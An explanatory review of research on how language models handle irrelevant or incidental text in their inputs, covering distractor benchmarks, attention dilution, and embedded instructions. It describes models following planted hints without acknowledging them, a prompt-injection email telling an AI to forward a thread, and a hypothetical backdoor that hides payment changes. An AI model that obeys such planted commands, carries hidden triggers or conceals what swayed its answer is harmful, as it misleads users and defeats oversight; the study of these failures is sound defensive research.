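# How language models respond to incidental content in their inputs

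## What does it mean for a language model to attend to incidental content?

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes an input, such as a question, a document or the record of a conversation, and produces an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece based on everything before it. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *The Intrusion Pathway* that current models rarely receive a question without other text, such as passages from a search engine, results from software tools or fragments of earlier conversation. Incidental content is any part of the input that the request neither mentions nor needs. Most of it is clutter, but occasionally it is something the user would badly want to hear about or something an attacker planted.

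"Attending" to incidental content can mean at least four different things for a language model, and evidence about one often settles little about the others.

### Tokens, attention and training

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, explains that a model can typically take in only a fixed maximum number of tokens at once, called the context window. When a ChatGPT conversation exceeds the window, OpenAI shortens the history, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not notice. Everything left in the window is available to the model, whoever wrote it. Chat software labels each message with its source (developer, user, tool). But *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a way to separate instructions from data inside the model, notes that a standard model turns both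 into numbers in the same way.

Each token becomes a list of numbers, a vector, which the model revises through a stack of layers. Attention is the step that moves information between positions in the text. For a given position, the model computes a weight $\alpha_p$ for each position $p$ up to and including that one, and adds up what those positions offer, $v_p$, in proportion to the weights:

$$o = \sum_p \alpha_p v_p, \qquad \alpha_p \ge 0, \qquad \sum_p \alpha_p = 1$$

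A layer computes many of these mixtures in parallel, each in its own attention head. The usual formula for the weights, the softmax, never gives exactly zero, so an incidental paragraph contributes at least a little to every mixture that covers it. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

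Training sets the numbers that control how the model processes text, usually in four stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it does the same on example conversations that show good answers. In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model attempts problems whose solutions a program can verify, such as in mathematics or code, and training strengthens whatever led to correct solutions.

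### Four senses of attending

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email thread in which colleagues are setting the date of a product launch. The thread also contains a pasted canteen lunch menu, a notice that a supplier's payment account has changed, and an instruction for any AI reading the message to forward the thread to an outside address.

In the weakest sense, a model attends to content if it represents that content in its activations, the vectors it computes while processing text. Researchers look for these representations with a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as its input. In *Get my drift?* (2024), Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues recorded activations before and after a model processed a retrieved text, and trained a probe on the difference. On six models, the probe separated clean texts from texts with a planted instruction almost perfectly, scoring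 above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The test set included kinds of instruction absent from the probe's training. So the order to forward the thread is very likely represented in the model's activations, whether or not the model follows it.

A trace of this kind can be present without affecting the model's answer. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) reports a lookup task in which some layer nearly always encoded where the right entry was, even when the model answered wrongly. A probe shows that a classifier can find the information, but not whether the rest of the model uses it.

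The second sense is influence, which means that the content changes the output, whether or not the model mentions it. Researchers can test for this by running the same request with and without the content and comparing the results. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, did this with insertions as small as a single random word, such as "Promotion", placed before an unrelated question. GPT-2 XL and several Llama models became more likely to produce that word, often by a factor of 10 to 100. This counts as influence even though the starting probabilities were so low, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, that the shift would often leave the answer unchanged.

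Influence can also be hard to spot in the wording. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), a model keeping the word "lighthouse" secret wrote a story about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Telling the model to actively hide the secret did not remove the effect. A model hiding "patience" wrote about a man hurling a plate and speeding down a highway, and across the experiment the stories tended to avoid the secret consistently enough to reveal most of it.

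A model reports content when it mentions it explicitly in its answer. Any such mention changes the output and so counts as influence, but content often influences an answer without being reported. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions and kept the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The rate at which the 12 open-weight reasoning models acknowledged the hint in their written reasoning ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. In a keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are all that many users see. Closed models show the same pattern on medical questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini followed a wrong hint 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of those wrong-hint cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

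Failure to report is only interesting if the model could have reported. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, builds this condition into a definition. For each test item, let $R^{\text{open}}$ be 1 if the model mentions a safety-critical finding under an open instruction ("report all clinically significant findings") and 0 if it does not. Let $R^{\text{task}}$ be the same under a narrow one. The gap is

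$$IG = R^{\text{open}} - R^{\text{task}}$$

averaged over items where $R^{\text{open}} = 1$. Applied to the email thread, the payment notice counts as an omission only if the same model brings it up when the user asks for everything notable.

The last sense, obeying, applies only to content in the form of a command. A standard test places the same short command once among the instructions and once inside the data, then compares the outputs. A model that separates instructions from data well carries out the command only when it is among the instructions. A model can also ignore a command without reporting it. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) gave two models about 4,300 emails with planted instructions and asked for summaries with an alert on anything suspicious. The models were LLaMA-3.3-70B and SecAlign-70B, a LLaMA model with extra training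 against such attacks. Neither sent any unauthorised emails, but LLaMA flagged 89.8% of the planted instructions and SecAlign flagged 54.6%. A benchmark that counted only obedience would miss this difference and rate the models equal.

### Kinds of context

Studies of distraction mostly use factual questions and sort the surrounding text by its relation to the question. Kukreja and colleagues use five categories, which they illustrate with the prompt "The capital of Germany is", and report how much each kind of context changes the logit of "Berlin". If the other logits stay the same, a change of −1.1 cuts the odds of "Berlin" to about a third, and a change of +4.8 multiplies them by about 120.

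| Kind | Example from Kukreja and colleagues | Change in logit of "Berlin" | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden: contains the answer | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 | Use it |
| Counterfactual: asserts a rival answer | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 | Keep "Berlin" and point out the conflict, unless the question is what the document claims |
| Related: same relation, different subject | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 | Take the pattern, not the answer |
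| Irrelevant: a coherent statement from another domain | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 | No change |
| Random: an arbitrary word or string | "Calculator." | −0.2 | No change |

Golden context is not incidental, because the request needs it. The bottom two rows are pure distractors, which are incidental content that should not change the answer. The irrelevant sentence hurt performance more than the random word here, and a longer sentence about computers hurt it even more (−2.3).

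Labels for context vary more between papers than the table suggests. *CUB* (2025), a benchmark of methods for handling context, divides context into gold, conflicting and irrelevant. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, use gold, relevant, distracting and random. Their "random" documents are whole Wikipedia passages drawn by chance, most of which would count as irrelevant in the table above. They reported that adding such passages could raise accuracy by up to 35%. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the benefit under the original setup, but it weakened or vanished with newer models, proper chat formatting and room for longer answers. Results about "random context" therefore need to be reported with the definition and settings used.

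The word "related" is similarly confusing, because related text can help or hurt. The sentence about France helped, and Niu and colleagues found the same with an ambiguous prompt about the language people speak in Argentina. Adding a sentence about Russian in Russia changed Llama's top guesses from "love" and "football" to "Spanish". Yet Cuconasu and colleagues found that closely related passages without the answer lowered accuracy. In their example, a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse appears with a passage about the colour of his wife Joséphine's horse. The likely difference is that the France sentence shows what kind of answer the prompt calls for, while the Joséphine passage supplies a wrong answer of the kind the question asks for. A hard distractor is a distractor that, like the Joséphine passage, resembles the material needed for the answer.

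### Signals, embedded instructions and triggers

The five-way scheme has no natural place for the payment notice. A question-answering test would count it as a distractor because it does not alter the launch date, but the user would want to know about it. Content like this is an unasked-for signal, and the right response is to mention it briefly alongside the summary. Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and it includes a similar example from programming, in which a model fixing one bug should point out other bugs it notices, without necessarily fixing them. But a summary that also mentioned the lunch menu would be worse, and the same document lists excessive warnings among the faults to avoid.

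The order to forward the thread is an embedded instruction, a command inside material the model was given to read. When an attacker plants one for the model to obey, the attack is called a prompt injection. Developers largely agree on how models should treat embedded instructions by default. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) sets out the usual order of authority, in which system instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in third-party content. OpenAI gives quoted text, attachments and tool outputs no authority by default. In its example, a web page contains a message "to language models" demanding that they insert a link, and the right answer leaves the link out. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) says that if a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should not follow them but should take into account that the email contains them. For the launch thread,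 this means the model should summarise it, forward nothing, and probably tell the user about the embedded instruction.

A model should not ignore every embedded instruction. If it is summarizing a thread in which a colleague writes "please confirm the date by Friday", the summary should include that request. A developer can also give quoted text some authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's assistant receives a customer's quoted preferences, with permission to adapt its style to them. The quoted text includes requests for a thank-you line at the end of each reply and for any shipping discount the customer wants. The assistant should add the thank-you line, which is a matter of style, but refuse the discount.

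A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when a particular trigger, a word, phrase or pattern, is in the input. An attacker might, for instance, train a model to leave payment changes out of its summaries whenever an email signature contains a certain odd phrase. The right response to a trigger is whatever the model would have done without it. An embedded instruction works through its meaning, so a careful reader can at least see that it is a command. A trigger can be any harmless string, and its power lies in the model's training. (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues use "trigger" differently, for the lead-in sentence that urges a model to follow an injected command.)

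### Why relevance depends on the task

The label for a piece of text can change with the user's question or with whether the text is true. If the user asks what is for lunch on Thursday, the menu becomes golden context and the launch discussion becomes clutter. If the user asks whether the thread contains anything aimed at AI systems, the order to forward it is the answer. If the user asks where to pay the supplier, the notice is golden if genuine and counterfactual if fraudulent, even if the wording is identical.

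Even for a fixed question, the label "irrelevant" can cover different kinds of content. Niu and colleagues pair a prompt asking which continent Greece is in with the statements "Messi is a football player", "Japan is in Asia" and "Greece is in Asia". Under a common definition, all three are irrelevant because none contains the right answer, even though the last answers the question incorrectly.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how far the right action depends on the user's request. They built 4,200 pairs of professional emails, in which only one email of each pair falsely claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply. They showed each email to a model under two user prompts. One asked only for a summary of pending correspondence, so the model should send nothing, while the other asked it to reply and confirm receipt. LLaMA-3.3-70B sent a reply more than 97% of the time when the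 user had authorised one, and about half the time when the user had asked only for a summary. Two classifiers that saw the email but not the user's request could barely tell the emails in a pair apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. Meta built those classifiers to catch cruder attacks, so a different classifier might succeed. But no classifier could tell from the email alone whether the user had authorised a reply.

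Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the point into an informal impossibility argument. An attacker can always supply a false claim that, if true, would make an action appropriate, such as "the department head has approved this refund". A model that cannot check such claims must either reject them all, which blocks genuine approvals, or accept them, which lets forgeries through. The argument applies only when the model cannot check, since outside evidence can help distinguish genuine claims from false ones. The payment notice is one such claim. An assistant can mention it and suggest that somebody ring the supplier on a number that did not come from the email.

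## How much does irrelevant text change a model's answers?

The best-known early test is *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic word problems, just before the question. In one problem, Maria buys soap at $8 a bar, each bar lasts two months, and the model has to work out what she spends in a year. The added sentence is about a neighbour who buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 gave the right answer, $48, without that sentence, but answered $96, $960 or $192 with it, depending on the style of prompt.

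When the prompt included a worked example with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 95.0% on the original problems to 72.4% on the same problems with an irrelevant sentence added. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem (63.1%) than when it was on another topic (80.7%). Reusing a character's name from the problem also lowered accuracy, while the size of the number in the added sentence mattered less.

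Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of the problems were still answered correctly with every irrelevant sentence they tried. This is a strict measure, since each problem had about 40 variants. A model with a 98% chance of getting each variant right, independently of the others, would get all 40 right less than half the time.

The choice of problems also shaped the result. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, so the model got 95 of 100 right before irrelevant text was added. A test built this way can show irrelevant text turning right answers into wrong ones, but it can rarely show the text correcting wrong answers.

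### Adding more distractors

In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built GSM-DC, a benchmark that controls how many distractors a problem contains. A program draws a graph whose nodes are quantities and whose arrows show which quantities depend on others. One path through the graph leads to the answer. The program then adds distractors, which are quantities that may depend on those along the path but never affect them, so the answer stays the same. It then turns the graph into sentences. In a simple problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, the number of Zion Markets in the Science Park is one higher, and the model has to find the second number. A distractor might relate the numbers of two kinds of shop on the Engineering Campus.

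The program has the correct solution path, so it can check the reasoning as well as the answer. A solution counts toward step accuracy only if every equation is right and uses quantities the model has already defined. Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with two to five steps and up to 15 distractors. On five-step problems, going from one distractor to 15 cut step accuracy from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1.

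Those figures overstate the effect a user would notice. Accuracy on the final answer also fell, but stayed relatively high. The benchmark counts a model as departing from the reasoning path if it calculates an unneeded quantity, even if its final answer is right. The irrelevant text does affect the model's reasoning in such cases, but often without making the answer wrong.

Yang and colleagues also report that distractors do more damage when a problem needs more steps. They fit the error rate to a power law, $E \propto m^{\delta}$, where $m$ is the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, the exponent $\delta$ rises from about 0.11 at two steps to 0.49 at five. With an exponent of 0.49, going from one distractor to 15 would nearly quadruple the error rate, but Grok's step errors rose only from 57% to 81%. They may have fitted the formula to a different score, so it is less trustworthy than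 the general trend.

Other models can handle far more irrelevant text on a different task. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) adds irrelevant rules to logical deductions fixed at four steps. Most of the open-weight models it tests remain stable with 32 irrelevant rules, and gpt-oss-20b still gets everything right with 128. But deepseek-r1-14b falls to 65% accuracy with 64. The number of distractors is therefore a poor predictor of how much accuracy drops unless the model and task are also known.

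### NoisyBench and the 80% drop

School arithmetic and logic puzzles are very different from the documents and chat logs that models usually handle. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of tasks with NoisyBench, which adds distractors to 11 existing datasets. The datasets cover answering questions from documents, reasoning, using software tools, and what the researchers call alignment, which includes a test of social bias. Each of the 2,766 questions appears without distractors, with random documents, with random chat histories from other users, and with a hard distractor. Most of the added texts average more than 12,000 tokens for nearly every dataset.

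The paper reports a drop of up to 80% in "state-of-the-art models". That figure belongs to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the smallest scorer of the seven even without distractors. It also depends on an unusual average. Lee and colleagues combine the 11 scores $x_i$ with a harmonic mean,

$$H = \frac{11}{\sum_{i=1}^{11} 1/x_i}$$

which gives very low scores an outsized effect. With hard distractors, the model's score on a test of online shop assistance fell from 10.2 to 0.8. That single score supplies more than 70% of the sum in the denominator and drags the harmonic mean down to 6.3. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores falls by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

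The next table shows each model's drop as a share of its score without distractors. The first three numeric columns use ordinary averages of the published scores, and the last shows the harmonic-mean drop that Lee and colleagues report.

| Model | Random documents | Random chats | Hard distractors | Hard distractors, harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 8% | 16% | 29% | 38.3% |
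| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8% | 17% | 26% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 15% | 13% | 25% | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 13% | 19% | 21% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 14% | 15% | 36% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 22% | 18% | 36% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25% | 23% | 45% | 80.6% |

These are still large losses, but they vary widely between tasks and models. Hard distractors lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on competition mathematics from 87.7 to 83.2, but its score on MultihopRAG, which requires combining facts from several documents, fell from 84.0 to 33.0. gpt-oss-120b lost less than five points on MultihopRAG.

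The measured effect also depends on the scoring rules. For most datasets, Lee and colleagues count a question as solved if at least one of several attempts succeeds, which can hide occasional mistakes. For the tool tasks they require every attempt to succeed, so a model that becomes slightly erratic can lose most of its score. They also describe the Qwen models in their main results and training experiments as the same, but report different untrained scores for them without explaining why. With random documents, Qwen3-4B scores 60.0 on competition mathematics in one table and 18.7 in another.

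A bigger problem is that some of the hard distractors point towards wrong answers. Lee and colleagues wanted text that looks relevant but has no bearing on the answer. They took existing material for the document datasets and had Gemini-2.5-Pro write the rest. Some of it fits that description, such as a story about a department store theft that never reveals the thief. But the distractor for a question about who has won the most Grammys for album of the year first says that Taylor Swift holds the record, with four wins. Further down, it contradicts this by crediting the engineer Serban Ghenea with five.

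In another example, from the social bias test BBQ, the model must say which of two parents "strictly obeys their husband". The correct answer is that there is not enough information. When the added text includes a story in which the woman accepts her husband's view, the model picks her. In its reasoning on the version without the story, the model recalls an instruction that each document "advocates for one specific option". If the prompt did contain that instruction, it presented the story as an argument for an answer, and the model was partly following evidence it had been told to consider. The filtering step would not catch a story that favours a wrong answer, because its final check screens only for text that gives away the right one.

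BBQ produced some of the largest drops in the study, from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1. Lee and colleagues attribute these drops to random distractors, but their results table lists both lower scores under hard distractors. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0.

The random documents and chats are therefore better evidence about distraction in the strict sense. They still lowered the ordinary average substantially, by 8% to 25%. But in a separate test with harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, random documents improved Gemini-2.5-Pro's results, raising its refusal rate from 36% to 50% without making it refuse more harmless requests.

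### Stable averages, unstable answers

An average can also stay the same while individual answers change in both directions. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) measures those changes using pseudo-words, random strings of letters such as "cfkywa" and "grfogdm" that contain no facts, arguments or instructions. Each context was about 10,000 tokens long and went into a separate message before the question.

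The researchers tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult expert questions) and SimpleQA (questions with short factual answers). Each model answered every question 20 times without extra text and twice with each of ten pseudo-word contexts. The researchers turned reasoning off or, where that was impossible, set it as low as they could.

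Let $s_{i0}$ be the model's chance of answering question $i$ correctly without extra text, and $s_{ij}$ its chance with context $j$. For $M$ contexts, the average change on that question is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}$$

The mean of $\Delta_i$ over all $N$ questions is the change in overall accuracy. Instability is the mean of the absolute changes, so gains and losses no longer cancel:

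$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

Worst-tail degradation looks only at the questions that suffered most. If $\Delta_{(1)}, \Delta_{(2)}, \dots$ are the changes in order from the largest loss upwards, and $m$ is the number of questions in the worst $K\%$, then

$$\mathcal{W}_K = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\Delta_{(\ell)}$$

Zhang and colleagues calculate worst-tail degradation over the worst 10% of questions. Suppose a test has ten questions and the pseudo-words have no effect on eight of them. On the ninth, the model's chance of a correct answer rises from 0.3 to 0.8, and on the tenth it falls from 0.9 to 0.4. The mean change is 0, and instability is $(0.5 + 0.5)/10 = 0.10$. The worst 10% is just the tenth question, so worst-tail degradation is 0.5.

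Both measures include chance differences as well as real ones. If a model gets a question right half the time and the added text has no effect, two sets of 20 attempts will still differ by about 12.5 percentage points on average. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly sampled the answers given without extra text, labelled some of the samples as if they came from the pseudo-word condition, and subtracted the resulting instability from the observed figures. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, chance accounted for 2.2 of the 4.6 points of instability.

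The table gives the corrected results for two of the benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Model | MMLU-Pro: mean change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation | GPQA: mean change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
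| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok-4.20, no reasoning | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Across all four benchmarks, overall accuracy changed by at most one point in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. Among the exceptions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite gained 8.5 on GPQA. GPT-4.1's overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro did not change, but it lost almost 20 points on its worst tenth of questions. Mistral-Large-3 lost 53 points on the worst tenth of GPQA (19 questions). On MMLU-Pro, the most improved and most degraded tenths together accounted for 88.3% of the total movement.

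The corrected figures are probably too low. Zhang and colleagues average over the ten contexts before taking absolute values, so a question that improves with some strings and suffers with others can look stable. The noise correction can also remove too much. Instability cannot be smaller than the size of the mean change, but for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA the corrected figure is 1.2 and the mean change is −2.1. To check the results for the worst questions, the researchers used half of the attempts to pick those questions and the other half to measure the loss. The measured loss was 12.0 rather than 10.0 for GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, and 61.7 rather than 53.2 for Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA.

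The individual errors are ordinary. When asked which team came second in its 2018–19 Champions League group, GPT-5.4 correctly answered Liverpool without the pseudo-words but incorrectly answered Napoli with them. In another case, the extra text helped. GPT-5.4 was asked which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, and the options included Z, which is not a vowel. It chose Z without the extra text and the correct answer, E, with it.

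The questions most affected by irrelevant text seem to differ from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' per-question changes was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.02. The tenth of questions that degraded most for one model overlapped with the same tenth for another only slightly more than random selections would. Noise cannot explain the lack of correlation, because each model's own pattern was fairly repeatable. When Zhang and colleagues split a model's attempts into halves, the changes measured in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73. They estimate that a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have appeared as at least 0.22.

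It is also hard to predict which answers will change. Ambiguous wording in a question had no detectable connection with how much the answer changed. Answers tended to change more when a model was already unsure, but its uncertainty did not predict whether they would get better or worse. A developer therefore cannot use one list of risky questions for every model.

Zhang and colleagues found that random tokens, web pages, and a chat in which the model had answered 20 unrelated questions also made GPT-5.4's answers unstable. The chat had the largest effect, perhaps because it most resembled the task. The different kinds of text affected partly overlapping sets of questions (average correlation 0.37 on MMLU-Pro). Ten tokens of pseudo-words had a measurable effect, but largely on different questions from those affected by 10,000 tokens (correlation 0.08).

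### Why the studies give such different impressions

Irrelevant text appears very harmful in NoisyBench but almost harmless in Zhang and colleagues' averages. This may be because models improved between the two studies, and newer models do resist some distractions better. *DERELAB* (2026) gives models a series of updates, some of them irrelevant to the conclusion. On easier problems, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer after 36.2% of the irrelevant updates, Llama-3.1-70B after 15.2%, and GPT-5.1 after 0.9%. The gap between the two Llama models shows that a model's size matters as well as its age.

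But newer models cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 lost nearly all its step accuracy in GSM-DC, while its overall accuracy hardly changed with Zhang and colleagues' pseudo-words. The kind of text probably explains the difference. A GSM-DC distractor is another equation about the same sort of shops, which the model can easily work into its solution, whereas the pseudo-words are random letters that it cannot use in a calculation.

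The closest comparison between studies is for gpt-oss-120b, which both Lee and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested on GPQA. It lost 2.9 points with random documents in NoisyBench and 2.1 with pseudo-words in the other study. These results are similar, but that may be partly luck because the studies used different scoring rules and reasoning settings. In NoisyBench, the model also lost 5.0 points with hard distractors and 12.3 with random chats. For this model and benchmark, the kind of added text made more difference than the choice of study.

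Researchers can also pick the most harmful example within one kind of text. *The Intrusion Pathway* does this by default, using whichever irrelevant sentence does the most damage on each prompt. With a random sentence, a typical one, or the same sentence every time, the general pattern inside the model persisted but the size of the damage changed. Results for the most harmful sentence estimate the risk from an unlucky or hostile input rather than the usual effect of irrelevant text.

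The choice of measure matters just as much. NoisyBench reports totals for each dataset, in which gains and losses can cancel out. A sharp drop in the average, which is common with hard distractors, means many answers must have got worse, but a very small change, as with pseudo-words, doesn't show how many individual answers changed. The average may be enough for choosing between models, but it is less useful to someone relying on a single answer.

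### Models from later in 2026

Text that is related to a question but doesn't contain the answer still makes at least some recent models less accurate. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a base model released without chat training, shows that adding such documents lowered scores on factual questions by 30% to 40%, even though the model's developers had already improved its results on standard tests of long inputs. They later reduced the loss to 10% with special training.

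For other recent models, changing the kind of filler has made little difference. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tests reasoning about real-world networks within very long inputs. Across five kinds of filler, GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 41% and 50%, and Gemini-3.8-Flash between 72% and 88%. Gemini did best with essays and worst with computer code, but no difference between two kinds was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the length increased from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, Gemini's score fell from 71% to 60%, which was also not statistically significant, and GPT-5.6-Luna's stayed between 38% and 44%. These results compare kinds and amounts of filler, so they do not show how the models would do without any. They also use overall accuracy, which could stay the same even if the models got different questions wrong each time.

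## How does irrelevant text affect the computation inside a model?

Comparing a model's answers with and without irrelevant text shows how much the answers change, but not why. To find out why, researchers use open-weight models, whose parameters are public. They record the numbers the model computes, alter some of them, and see whether the answer changes. The simplest explanation from this work starts with the formula for attention weights.

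### Dilution

An attention head gives each position $p$ in the text a score $s_p$, based on how well the vector there matches the vector at the current position. The softmax then turns the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_p = \frac{e^{s_p}}{\sum_q e^{s_q}}$$

Suppose a relevant token scores 5 and 100 irrelevant tokens each score 0. Since $e^5$ is about 148 and $e^0$ is 1, the relevant token gets 148/248 of the attention weight, or about 60%. With 1,000 irrelevant tokens it gets about 13%, and with 10,000 about 1.5%. Its share falls because there are more irrelevant tokens, even though each still scores 0.

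The relevant token would need a score of 7.3 to keep its 60% of the attention weight among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, and another 2.3 for each further tenfold increase in irrelevant text. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that, in general, the necessary gap in scores grows with the logarithm of the input length. It also analyses an alternative to the softmax that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero.

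*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) argues that dilution causes models' failures to find the right document in inputs of around a million tokens. The remedies it studies include multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the input length and shortlisting documents before the softmax.

*LongGuard* (2026) measures dilution in safety filters, which are models that classify text as harmful or harmless. An unsafe passage received a smaller share of attention as the harmless text around it grew. When the unsafe passage was repeated, it received more attention in an input of about 32,000 tokens than in one of about 250. The passage's share of the input therefore affected its attention more than the input's length did.

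### Why attention weight is not influence

A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors, so each vector's length matters as well as its weight. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) made this point about BERT, an early language model whose heads often put very large weights on the tokens that separate sentences. Changing those weights had no effect on BERT's predictions.

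Many attention heads in current models put much of their weight on a token with little meaning, such as the marker that opens the text, called an attention sink. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that sinks tend to have small value vectors, so they often contribute little to a head's output. Irrelevant text may therefore do less harm than its attention weight suggests if it takes that weight only from a sink.

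An experiment with typing errors shows that attention weights can be misleading. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) misspelt about a tenth of the words in school mathematics problems, which lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 34 percentage points. The misspelt words also drew a disproportionate share of attention. When the researchers gave the model the attention pattern from the clean problem but left the misspellings in place, accuracy fell by about another 14 points. Restoring both the attention pattern and the original words recovered about 24 of the 34 points.

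Restoring attention alone also did clear harm in two of the other three models. The tests were small, with 100 problems per model. Typing errors also aren't incidental content, because they damage the request itself. Filler such as "um" is closer to incidental content, and it barely affected accuracy.

### Why a few hard distractors do most of the damage

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) applied the softmax formula to hard distractors in *The First Drop of Ink*. They gave models a question and one passage containing the answer, then filled the rest of the input with distractors, up to about 128,000 tokens. The hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that matched the question in a keyword search but didn't contain the answer. The other distractors were either random Wikipedia passages or repeated filler text about green grass and blue sky.

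Accuracy fell steeply as the share of hard distractors rose from 0% to 10%, then much more slowly as the share rose further. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, the first 10% caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy, compared with the 10% it would have caused if every distractor did equal damage. The pattern was common across models, datasets and lengths, though not universal.

The softmax formula predicts this shape. Suppose the answer passage scores $\Delta_e$ higher than an easy distractor and $\Delta_h$ higher than a hard one. Treating each passage as a single token, and leaving out the question itself, the answer passage's weight among $N$ distractors is

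$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + N\left[(1-p)\,e^{-\Delta_e} + p\,e^{-\Delta_h}\right]}$$

where $p$ is the share of distractors that are hard. Take 100 distractors, with $\Delta_e = 8$ and $\Delta_h = 1$. The answer passage gets 97% of the weight when none of them are hard, 21% when ten are, 5% when fifty are and 3% when all of them are. The first ten hard distractors take most of the weight, so the other ninety have little left to take.

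Gao and colleagues tested whether real scores differ this much by examining the heads in Llama-3.1-8B that attend most strongly to the answer passage. Hard distractors scored 5.83 higher on average than the repeated filler, so each hard token received about 340 times as much weight as a filler token ($e^{5.83} \approx 340$). At that ratio, if hard distractors make up 10% of the distracting text, they receive about 97% of its weight.

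The formula does not explain all of the researchers' results. When they sharpened the softmax by dividing all scores by 0.9, accuracy fell at every share of hard distractors. Sharpening increases the advantage of the highest scores, so it should have helped if the only problem were that the answer passage gets too little weight. The researchers suggest that the model could not adapt because it was trained with the ordinary softmax.

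Their filtering experiments also don't fit well with the idea that hard distractors take nearly all the weight. In one, they started with 131,000 tokens, a fifth of them from hard distractors, and removed only random passages. If hard distractors take nearly all the weight, this should barely have changed the answer passage's share. Yet accuracy rose about as much as in a parallel test that removed hard distractors, until the input was down to 47,000 tokens. Random passages may take more weight than the repeated filler did, but length probably also lowers accuracy in some other way.

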